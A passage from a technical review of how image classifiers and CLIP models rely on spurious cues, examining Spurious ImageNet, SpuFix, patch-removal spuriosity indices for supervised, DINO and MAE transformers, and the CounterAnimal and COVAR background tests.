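ImageNet-21k has more than 21,000 classes, compared with 1,000 in the usual dataset, ImageNet-1k. Some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, have their own classes in the larger dataset. Neuhaus and colleagues expected pretraining on ImageNet-21k to help, because a network that has learned "bird feeder" as a separate class should be less likely to treat feeders as part of "hummingbird".

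The Spurious ImageNet table covers 77 models, some of which are the same design at different image sizes. The averages below were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Training data | Models | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, adversarial training | 2 | 0.641 | 0.630–0.651 |
| ImageNet-1k, ordinary training | 23 | 0.831 | 0.748–0.882 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 22 | 0.898 | 0.845–0.921 |
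| ImageNet-21k only | 14 | 0.915 | 0.808–0.951 |
| JFT-300M, semi-supervised | 4 | 0.905 | 0.875–0.924 |
| YFCC or Instagram, semi-supervised | 6 | 0.840 | 0.804–0.872 |
| Images with text (CLIP), then ImageNet-1k | 5 | 0.884 | 0.858–0.912 |
| EVA, pretrained to predict hidden parts of images | 1 | 0.919 | – |

Networks of the same design give a better comparison.

| Design | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
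|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.863 | 0.895 | – |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |
| Swin-L | – | 0.898 | 0.820 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved scores in almost every case, though not for the small DeiT3. Higher accuracy accounts for only part of the gain. VOLO-D5, the best model trained only on ImageNet-1k, scores 0.882 with 87.1% accuracy, while the pretrained ConvNeXt-L scores 0.910 with nearly the same accuracy (87.0%).

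Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k then usually reduced the benefit. Neuhaus and colleagues write that Swin follows this pattern too, but in their table its score rises after fine-tuning, from 0.820 to 0.898 for Swin-L and from 0.808 to 0.877 for Swin-B. For the other designs, the number of available labels could explain part of the drop. An ImageNet-21k classifier can label a flag "flag", but after fine-tuning the nearest label may be "flagpole". The ImageNet-21k classifier's higher score may therefore reflect a better choice of labels as well as better features.

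Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced models' reliance on spurious cues less than expected. Pretrained models can still score as low as 0.5 for bakery, flagpole, wing or pole. Flagpole is difficult for ImageNet-21k classifiers even before fine-tuning, although they have separate classes for the flag and the pole. ImageNet-21k also has a graffiti class, but models pretrained on it still mistook graffiti for freight cars in the 2022 version of the test. Neuhaus and colleagues suspect that the graffiti photographs in ImageNet-21k rarely resemble the graffiti on trains.

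More training photographs can also help, even without separate classes for the cues. The semi-supervised EfficientNets learned from JFT, a collection of 300 million photographs, using labels that an ImageNet classifier had assigned, so they had no new classes. The B5 version scored 0.924, compared with 0.829 for a version trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Extra data did not always help. A semi-supervised ResNet-50 scored 0.804 with YFCC and 0.850 with a billion Instagram photographs, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure scored 0.851.

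The ConvNeXt models again allow a comparison within one design, this time for image-text training. ConvNeXt-B scores 0.802 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, 0.859 after CLIP training and 0.892 after ImageNet-21k training. A large CLIP transformer scores 0.912, about the same as a ViT of that size pretrained on ImageNet-21k (0.914). All these CLIP models were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, so their scores don't measure the performance of zero-shot CLIP, the version that had the highest effective robustness in the spuriosity test.

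The table has no DINO or SimCLR model. BEiT and ConvNeXt V2 start with self-supervised training, in which they predict hidden patches much as MAE does, but they later learn from labels. Before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, BEiT V2 has the highest score, 0.951. Afterwards it scores 0.921, close to the supervised ViT-L's 0.914, so there is little sign of a lasting advantage.

### Do the cues transfer between networks?

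Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem with the training set, because cues found in one adversarially trained network also mislead ordinary ones. In a stricter search of OpenImages, they looked for photographs that showed the cue without the object and that all four classifiers still assigned to the object's class. They found between 77 (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) for each cue they examined. Many of the 77 showed red flowers, because OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so they also collected feeder photographs from Flickr.

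This is good evidence for the 100 cues in the dataset, but the other 222 have not been tested this way. As with Salient ImageNet, any cues that only other networks rely on would be missing.

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) use a different method to find spurious cues, starting from the image-text model CLIP. They take CLIP's zero-shot layer, where the weights for each class come from its name, and train it on ImageNet. They then look for phrases, unrelated to any class, that the new weights have moved towards. One such phrase for fire truck was "firemen". The trained model recognised all 1,000 artificial pictures of a peafowl, but only 5.3% of those generated from the prompt "firemen and a peafowl", and it classified 93.4% of that second set as fire trucks. Păduraru and colleagues report that such cues also mislead other recent models.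 Their pictures have two subjects, though, so a wrong answer may partly reflect how prominent the peafowl is.

### SpuFix

Because the class score is a sum of components, removing a cue requires no retraining. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever it is positive:

corrected score = zᵢ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum covers the components that people marked as spurious for class i. If the feeder component adds 4 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts 4, but if it contributes −2, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged.

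The spurious score of the network that supplied the components rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The score improved in 95 of the 100 classes, with the largest gain for bookshop, from 0.332 to 0.932. Neuhaus and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as a rather good sign, because some of the new errors are on photographs labelled puck or balance beam in which cropping has removed the object. They do not say how many of the new errors cropping explains.

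Applying the correction to another network means finding a substitute direction in its penultimate layer for each cue. The direction chosen is the one whose values across the class's training photographs most closely track αₗ. The improvement is much smaller for these networks: from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, from 0.850 to 0.859 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5. Accuracy changes by no more than 0.1 points for most models, though some versions of ResNet-50 lose 0.4 or more.

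The main result is partly circular, because SpuFix removes the same quantity that was used to rank the photographs for the test. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 30 more photographs, ten each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags, without using any network to choose them. The adversarially trained network classified 6 of the bird feeder photographs as hummingbird, 8 of the building photographs as gondola and 7 of the flag photographs as flagpole. With SpuFix, these counts fell to 3, 4 and 0.

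The new answers were often no better. Of the seven flags that the network no longer called flagpoles, it labeled five as parachutes and two as ties. ImageNet-1k has no class for flags, and "flagpole" was arguably the closest label available. The mislabeled photographs of bees on feeders are clearer errors, because ImageNet-1k does have a class for bees.

### Photographs chosen because they fooled a network

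Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs that misled at least two of the four classifiers. The dataset therefore cannot show how often models label feeder photographs in general "hummingbird", and the filter may also distort the ranking of models. Suppose two models each misclassify 40% of all feeder photographs, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the photographs that fool the first model, that model will be wrong on 100% of them and the second on 40%, although both rely on feeders equally.

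This effect is visible in ImageNet-A, an earlier set of difficult photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the set by discarding every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs, and 80 of those were then picked by hand. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy rose steeply among models better than ResNet-50, the network used for the filtering. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) tested 962 models and found the same steep rise above about 80% ImageNet accuracy.

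The filter for Spurious ImageNet is less strict, since only two of four networks need to agree. But all four are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so the filter could favour transformers and models with other training data. The scores of the ordinary ImageNet-1k models are consistent with this. Models from the three ordinary families used in the filter (ResNeXt, the original EfficientNet and the original ConvNeXt) average 0.813, other convolutional networks average 0.837, and transformers average 0.862. The groups also differ in age and training procedure, so the filter may not be the cause. Within a family, being used in the filter made no visible difference. ConvNeXt-B was used and scores 0.802, almost the same as the 0.803 of ConvNeXt-L, which was not used.

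The filter alone probably does not explain the low scores of adversarially trained networks. Salient ImageNet's network was not used to select the images, yet it scores 0.651, almost as low as the network that was. Both networks are also much less accurate than the others, and lower accuracy is a separate reason for a lower score.

The 30 photographs chosen without a network are the best evidence that the reliance on spurious cues is real, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 assigned 21 of them to the class associated with the cue. The photographs cover three cues, and Neuhaus and colleagues report results on them only for that network, with and without SpuFix, so they cannot confirm the ranking of models.

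Later papers obtain cue-only pictures in other ways. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) makes them with an image generator, which avoids filtering large numbers of web photographs, but the images are artificial again. *DASH* (2025) searches a huge web collection for real photographs that lead a multimodal language model to report an object that isn't there, so it again selects pictures by the errors they cause. Hosseini and colleagues reuse the 100 classes to test multimodal language models, but use a language model to generate new cues for each class. A fairer ranking of classifiers would need far more than 30 cue-only photographs, chosen by people without consulting any network.

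## Supervised, DINO and MAE transformers compared by removing image patches

Spurious ImageNet tests models on photographs without the object. With a vision transformer, testers can instead delete part of any photograph from the input without replacing it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* to compare three transformers with the same architecture, one trained with supervision, one with DINO and one with MAE. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*.

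### Removing a patch without replacing it

All three models are ViT-B/16 networks, which split a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and turn each patch into a token. Each token encodes its patch's position, and the attention layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can remove a patch by deleting its token and passing on the other 195 unchanged. This avoids covering the patch with a black square, which could mislead the network.

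Jain and colleagues found that dropping image patches changed a transformer's predictions less than blacking them out. They also trained a transformer on images with half the patches dropped. It responded to missing patches much like a normally trained transformer, so transformers, unlike ResNets, don't need to be retrained before this kind of test.

However, an image with missing patches still differs from the training images. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed little when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but changed increasingly beyond that unless the network had been retrained on incomplete images.

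Removing one patch in 196 is well within the safe range, but the effect is also small. In photographs that all three models recognise, removing the most influential patch changed the probability of the correct class by an average of 6 percentage points for the supervised model, 5 for DINO and 3 for MAE. With changes this small, even a slight general disturbance from the missing patch could affect the results.

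A patch may also affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to what it shows. *LibraGrad* (2024) suggests that a transformer might use some patches as a scratchpad for its internal calculations. Removing a patch of blank sky could then lower the model's confidence even if the sky provided no evidence about the class.

### The token-based spuriosity index

The token-based spuriosity index (TSI) compares the influence of patches outside the object's bounding box with that of patches inside it. For each photograph, the calculation has four steps:

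1. Run the network on all 196 patches and record p, the probability it gives to the correct class.
2. Remove patch k, run the network again and record the new probability, p₋ₖ. The influence of the patch is zₖ = |p − p₋ₖ|. Repeat this for every patch.
3. Count the patches inside ImageNet's bounding box as core and those outside it as non-core.
4. Divide the non-core influence by the core influence.

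The average index (A-TSI) and the maximum index (M-TSI) differ only in the last step:

A-TSI = (average zₖ outside the box) / (average zₖ inside the box)

M-TSI = (largest zₖ outside the box) / (largest zₖ inside the box)

A value above 1 means that the patches outside the box have more influence, which suggests that the model relies on spurious features. Suppose a picture has five patches, and the two inside the box have influences of 0.06 and 0.02, while the three outside have 0.08, 0.01 and 0. A-TSI, the ratio of the averages, is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, but M-TSI, the ratio of the maximums, is 0.08/0.06 = 1.33. M-TSI is better at detecting a small, strong cue, such as a watermark, so Kang and colleagues generally prefer it.

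M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects, regardless of what the model relies on. If influence were unrelated to the object, the most influential patch would fall outside a 20-patch box 90% of the time (176/196), but outside a 140-patch box only 29%. A-TSI avoids this bias because it compares averages.

Both versions can miss a cue that covers many patches. If water fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and the probability of "otter" may hardly change even if the model depends on the water. This may be why removing patches one at a time did poorly when Covert and colleagues compared ways of ranking patches by importance. They deleted patches from most to least important and averaged the probability of the correct class as they went, so lower scores are better. On ten ImageNet classes, the ranking from single removals scored 0.917, compared with 0.951 for a random order and 0.691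 for their own method, which considers many combinations of patches.

Kang and colleagues compared their patch ranking with GradCAM's by removing the 20 patches that each ranked highest. The supervised model's confidence changed by 20 points with their ranking and 11 points with GradCAM's. This is weak evidence for their ranking, because GradCAM did no better than a random order in the test by Covert and colleagues.

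Step 2 takes an absolute value, so a distracting object counts as influential even when the model is right despite it and becomes more confident in the correct class once the object is removed. The 2026 version drops the absolute value and gives such patches a negative influence. This separates helpful cues from harmful ones, but positive and negative influences can then cancel out in A-TSI. The scores below come from the 2025 version.

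### DINO has the lowest scores

Kang and colleagues used ImageNet's validation photographs, except 11,221 whose bounding boxes cover more than 160 patches. All three models correctly classified 26,317 of the rest, and at least one model misclassified the other 12,458. The table gives average scores.

| Photographs | Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by all three models | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
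| | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| – box of 1–40 patches | M-TSI | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| – box of 121–160 patches | M-TSI | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Misclassified by at least one model | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| – box of 1–40 patches | M-TSI | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| – box of 121–160 patches | M-TSI | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

On the photographs that all three models recognise, DINO has the lowest average on both indices for every size of box. MAE is close to the supervised model and usually slightly worse. The differences are much smaller on the other photographs, where MAE has a lower M-TSI than the supervised model.

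M-TSI varies widely across the recognised photographs, with a standard deviation between 0.64 and 0.76, about as large as the averages or larger. A few photographs with very high ratios can therefore raise a model's average considerably.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on non-core features when they classify a photograph correctly. The overall M-TSI averages support this because they are higher on the misclassified set, but that difference comes from photographs with smaller objects. For boxes of more than 80 patches, the supervised and MAE models have lower M-TSI on the misclassified set than on the recognised one. The index is also less reliable when a model is wrong, because the correct class may have a probability close to zero, and the index then divides one tiny change by another.

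### Pucks, space bars and rapeseed

Some classes have high scores whichever way the model was trained. These four are among the ten highest for all three models on correctly classified photographs:

| Class | Supervised M-TSI | DINO M-TSI | MAE M-TSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |
| Rapeseed | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.68 |

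DINO's average is low, but it has the highest score for the ping-pong ball class and scores higher than MAE for space bar and puck.

The three top-ten lists contain 17 different classes. Five of them are in Hard ImageNet: space bar, puck, volleyball, balance beam and miniskirt. The two studies chose their classes differently, one from the neurons of a ResNet and the other from patch removal in transformers, so the overlap is good evidence that the surroundings matter in these classes. No class appears in all three lists for the misclassified photographs, where many classes probably have only a few examples.

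Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring photographs and found four common causes. Some objects are tiny, such as a ball that fits in one patch. Others appear with something more prominent, which in sports photographs is often a person. Some classes, such as space bar and typewriter keyboard, can have nearly identical photographs. Some boxes are drawn inconsistently, around a few plants in one rapeseed photograph and around the whole field in another.

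In the rapeseed example with the smaller box, the index counts the other plants as non-core, even though a model that uses them is using core features. The opposite error also occurs. A rectangle around an otter includes some of the water, which the index counts as core. For the 2026 version, Kang and colleagues repeated the calculation on a subset of ImageNet, using outlines of the objects instead of boxes. M-TSI usually rose slightly, because influential patches near the object's edge now counted as non-core. A-TSI tended to fall, because the outline excluded background patches that had lowered the average influence inside the box.

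### How often noise gives the same answer

The 2026 version also compares patch removal with noise on 4,375 photographs from 20 classes, using core masks from Salient ImageNet. Kang and colleagues added noise of σ = 0.25, the strength that Singla and colleagues had used, to either the core region or everything outside it. They then calculated a noise spuriosity index (NSI):

NSI = (probability lost to noise outside the core) / (probability lost to noise on the core)

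Each photograph has one of four outcomes:

| | NSI of 1 or less | NSI above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **TSI of 1 or less** | Both methods indicate reliance on the core | Only noise indicates reliance on spurious features |
| **TSI above 1** | Only patch removal indicates reliance on spurious features | Both methods indicate reliance on spurious features |

The methods agree if a photograph falls in the top left or bottom right cell. They agreed most often for DINO:

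| Comparison | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-TSI and noise | 59.5% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| M-TSI and noise | 62.9% | 77.3% | 67.0% |

Kang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the two methods give broadly consistent results. But two methods can agree often by chance if the same answer is common in both. If each put 80% of photographs at 1 or below, independently of the other, they would agree on whether a photograph was above 1 in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

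This matters most for DINO. Its A-TSI on the recognised validation photographs averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so at most about 7% of those photographs can score 1 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the same holds for the 4,375 photographs, A-TSI indicates reliance on the core for nearly all of them. The 79.5% agreement then mainly shows that noise also indicates reliance on the core in about four-fifths of the photographs. That supports the finding that DINO usually relies on the object, but it gives little evidence about whether A-TSI can identify the photographs where DINO does not.

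The two methods can disagree and both be right, because noise affects a whole region at once, while A-TSI averages the effects of removing single patches. For example, if removing each of 46 core patches changes the probability by 0.005 and removing each of 150 background patches changes it by 0.002, A-TSI is 0.002/0.005 = 0.4, so a core patch matters more than a background patch on average. If these effects simply add up and noise has the same effect as removal, noise in the core changes the probability by 0.23 and noise in the background changes it by 0.30. NSI is then 1.3, because the background has a larger total effect.

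Kang and colleagues point out that other disagreements may come from rough masks or unnatural pictures in the noise test. NSI can also mislead when noise on the core happens to raise the probability of the correct class. If a model loses 10 points from noise on the background and gains one point from noise on the object, NSI is −10, which counts as reliance on the core. The published agreement rates combine the cells of each diagonal, so they do not show which kind of disagreement is more common.

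### What the shared architecture does and does not control

All three models are ViT-B/16 networks, so differences in architecture or patch size cannot explain their scores. Of the two self-supervised models, DINO has about half the M-TSI of MAE on the recognised photographs, while MAE's is close to the supervised model's. Training without labels therefore does not by itself reduce reliance on the surroundings.

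Kang and colleagues attribute DINO's low scores to its teacher-student training, which they believe transfers mostly robust and useful features. DINO's attention maps offer some support because, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), they look remarkably like object outlines, although DINO learns without labels. In the earlier noise test by Singla and colleagues, self-supervised transformers, trained with DINO or MoCo, also had a higher average relative core sensitivity than supervised ones, but the advantage disappeared when measured by the drop ratio.

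The training objectives suggest another possible reason. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes MAE-style training as minimising the average squared error of the reconstructed pixels:

L = (1/|M|) × Σ over i in M of ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ is the original content of patch i and x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction. An error in the water adds as much to the loss as an equal error in the otter, so the network has to represent both. DINO only has to match the teacher's output for another view of the same photograph, which does not require representing every detail of the background. But two views of an otter may both contain water, so DINO may still learn to use the water as a cue.

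The comparison cannot test either explanation, because the networks may differ in more than their training objective. The most important uncertainty is whether the self-supervised networks were fine-tuned to name classes or only given a new last layer, which Kang and colleagues do not say. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that MAE does poorly when its features are used as they are, but catches up with DINO after the whole network is fine-tuned. If Kang and colleagues used a fully fine-tuned MAE, labels had also shaped its features, which could explain why it scores so much like the supervised model.

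The models may also differ in how well they cope with missing patches in general. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025), researchers progressively hid random patches from several families of transformers. Averaged over all stages of removal, DINO models kept 88% of their original accuracy and supervised models kept 79%.

Differences in how well models tolerate missing patches could affect A-TSI. Suppose the average influence is 0.03 inside the box and 0.01 outside, for an A-TSI of 0.33. If removing any patch from a less tolerant model adds 0.01 to both averages, its A-TSI is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, although it uses the same evidence. Part of DINO's advantage may therefore come from its tolerance of missing patches. This is unlikely to explain MAE's high scores, since MAE is trained on images with most of their patches hidden.

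Released versions of a ViT-B/16 can also differ in training data, augmentation and training length. The study includes only one network for each method, so its results can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the objective, or show how much the index would change if the same training were repeated.

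## Eighteen CLIP models compared by the image regions they use

Removing one patch at a time can miss a cue that covers many patches, such as a stretch of water. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Aishwarya Agarwal, Srikrishna Karanam and Vineet Gandhi grouped similar patches and blocked each group together. They compared 18 CLIP models this way because they doubted that CounterAnimal, a test of CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, could show why a model fails.

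### CounterAnimal

Most earlier tests looked for cues that mislead networks trained on ImageNet, and CLIP may have learned different ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's own failures. They collected photographs of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, discarded the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 on the photographs and kept the classes where its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each class, the easy group contains the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate.

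The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model that sorted them recognises 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass.

Networks trained on ImageNet labels lose less accuracy between the two groups than CLIP models of the same design. A ViT-B/32 loses 23.5 points with OpenAI's CLIP training and 15.5 with ImageNet training, while a ViT-B/16 loses 16.5 and 10.0 points, respectively. This reverses the result of *Spuriosity Rankings*, where zero-shot CLIP had the highest effective robustness.

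The choice of photographs could explain both results, since an ImageNet network picked out the cues in the earlier test and a CLIP model in this one. The CLIP model used for sorting also has the largest drop of those tested, at 30.2 points.

### Other reasons for a drop in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues argue that accuracy can mislead about whether a model relies on the background. In one example, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, but relies on the water around it. In another, CLIP relies on the animal itself but mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah. The first counts as a success on CounterAnimal and the second as a failure, although only the first shows reliance on the background. CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs can also differ in more than background, including pose, viewpoint and the size of the animal.

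Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked how much of the drop remains without the original background. They used segmentation software to cut out the animals, placed them on grey and enlarged them. For a large CLIP transformer, the gap between the easy and hard groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, leaving more than half of it. The background may not explain all of the 6.5-point reduction, because enlarging the animals also reduces differences in their size. *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background.

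### Blocking groups of patches

Agarwal and colleagues call their method concept cluster importance (CCI). It needs no retraining and works on one image and one class name at a time:

1. CLIP's image transformer turns the picture into patch tokens, plus a summary token that collects information from them. The final summary token represents the whole picture.
2. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the patch tokens into seven groups with similar values. One group might cover a bird's body and another the water.
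3. The similarity s between the picture and the class name is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
4. For each group k, CCI sets the attention paid to its patches to zero, so that the summary token cannot draw on them, and calculates the new similarity sₖ.
5. The group's importance is its share of the total loss in similarity:

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Suppose the similarity is 0.30. Blocking the bird lowers it to 0.22, blocking the water lowers it to 0.28, and blocking any other group leaves it unchanged. The drops are 0.08 and 0.02, so the bird gets a weight of 0.8 and the water 0.2. Giving each patch the weight of its group produces a heatmap.

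Results were stable with anywhere from three to ten groups. *Concept Regions Matter* describes the blocking as happening at every layer, but its supplement places it only in the last block. Blocking the water only in the last block might not remove all its influence, because the tokens for the bird may already contain information from the water.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the heatmaps with a deletion test like the one by Covert and colleagues. They replaced pixels with noise, starting with the most important, about 0.5% at a time, until they had replaced roughly half the image. They also ran the reverse test, called insertion, which starts with a blank image and reveals the most important pixels first. Each score is the area under the resulting accuracy curve.

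| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

These scores are for ImageNet, with heatmaps for the correct class. CCI also did best when CLIP had to match photographs with captions. In a user study, 41 participants chose its maps over those of the other three methods in 91.2% of comparisons. This shows that the maps look sensible to people, but it is weaker evidence that they match what CLIP uses.

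### Object errors and background errors

To classify an error, Agarwal and colleagues make a heatmap for the class the model wrongly chose. They outline the foreground with segmentation software, then attribute the error to the foreground or the background based on the heatmap's overlap with each. The outlines are accurate, with an average IoU of 0.93 against existing ImageNet masks. For errors driven by the foreground, they use the language model GPT-4o to assess whether the chosen class looks similar to the correct one.

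On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. These errors affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar-looking classes.

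However, this method probably undercounts the effect of the background. CCI can detect a background that suggests a wrong answer, but not the absence of one that usually suggests the right answer. Suppose snow helps CLIP recognise polar bears. Without it, the model may classify a polar bear on grass as a "brown bear" based on the animal itself. The heatmap for "brown bear" would then cover the animal, and the error would count as driven by the foreground, even though the model would have been right on snow.

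The method also counts accompanying objects as foreground, because it prompts the segmentation software for all foreground objects. When CLIP labels a polar bear "bucket" or a park bench "squirrel", the method does not count this as a background error, although a bucket is not part of a bear. The figures therefore cover only some of the spurious features that Salient ImageNet labels.

### COVAR: 396,000 edited pictures

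CounterAnimal has only two backgrounds per class and does not control the animal's size or pose. Agarwal and colleagues therefore made COVAR (Controlled Variants), which starts with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects. They used an image editor, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 pictures.

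Each of these then has 11 further versions, which change one other property at a time:

- **Scale** (four versions): an image generator extends the scene around the object, so that the object takes up less of the picture.
- **Viewpoint** (two versions): another generator shows the object from a new angle.
- **Flips** (two versions): the picture is a mirror image or upside down.
- **Rotation, translation and crop** (one version each): the picture turns by up to 45 degrees, shifts by up to 20%, or keeps only the central 60–90% of its area.

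The total is 396,000 pictures, including the 33,000 starting pictures. Every version also has a new background, so COVAR cannot show the effect of a smaller object or a new viewpoint in the original surroundings.

Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

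The result also supports the objection that CCI misses lost cues. The model misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and CCI attributed 15.6% of those errors to the background. Those errors make up 7.5% of all the pictures, compared with a 23.8-point drop in accuracy. Since the editor was told to change only the background, the remaining 16 points or more must come largely from the loss of familiar surroundings or from flaws in the edited pictures. Visible damage to the objects is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the objects.

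### The 18 models

All 18 models classified the pictures zero-shot, choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Four of the training sets come from the web: DataComp and DFN, which are carefully filtered, LAION-2B, which is less carefully filtered, and OpenAI's, which is private. The SigLIP models were trained on a fifth set, WebLI. The model names give sizes as B, L, H or bigG, from smallest to largest.

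The table gives results for the pictures with new backgrounds, and the background's share of errors when the object is also smaller. The models are ordered by the share of all pictures they get wrong because of the background, which is a model's error rate multiplied by the background's share of its errors.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Background's share of errors | Background errors, share of all pictures | Background's share of errors, smaller objects |
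|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 30.2% |
| ViT-H/14, 224 pixels | DFN-5B | 63.2% | 16.2% | 6.0% | 29.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4% | 29.6% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI | 57.6% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 28.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 33.8% |
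| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP B/16 | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16, 384 pixels | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16, 512 pixels | WebLI | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1% | 39.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 30.1% |
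| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP 2 B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% | 45.7% |

With new backgrounds, SigLIP 2 B/32 depends most on the background by either measure, but the model that depends least differs between the two. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has the lowest share of background errors, partly because it makes so many other errors. The ViT-H/14 with 378-pixel input makes the fewest background errors and has the highest average accuracy over all the kinds of variation, at 56.8%. For twelve of the 18 models, the background's share of errors lies between 14.0% and 17.1%, so their order means little.

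Smaller patches seem to reduce reliance on the background in some training runs and not in others, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they do so consistently. In the DataComp models, the share falls from 23.6% with 32-pixel patches to 14.2% with 16-pixel ones. Among OpenAI's models, the version with 32-pixel patches has the lower share in seven of the eight sets of pictures. The exception is the set with smaller objects.

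Larger models are more accurate, but background errors don't make up a smaller share of their mistakes. From ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rises from 59.7% to 61.6%, while the share of errors due to the background goes from 16.9% to 17.8%. On CounterAnimal, the accuracy drop for the same two models shrinks from 16.0 to 10.6 points, which Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Both results are possible if larger models make fewer errors of every kind.

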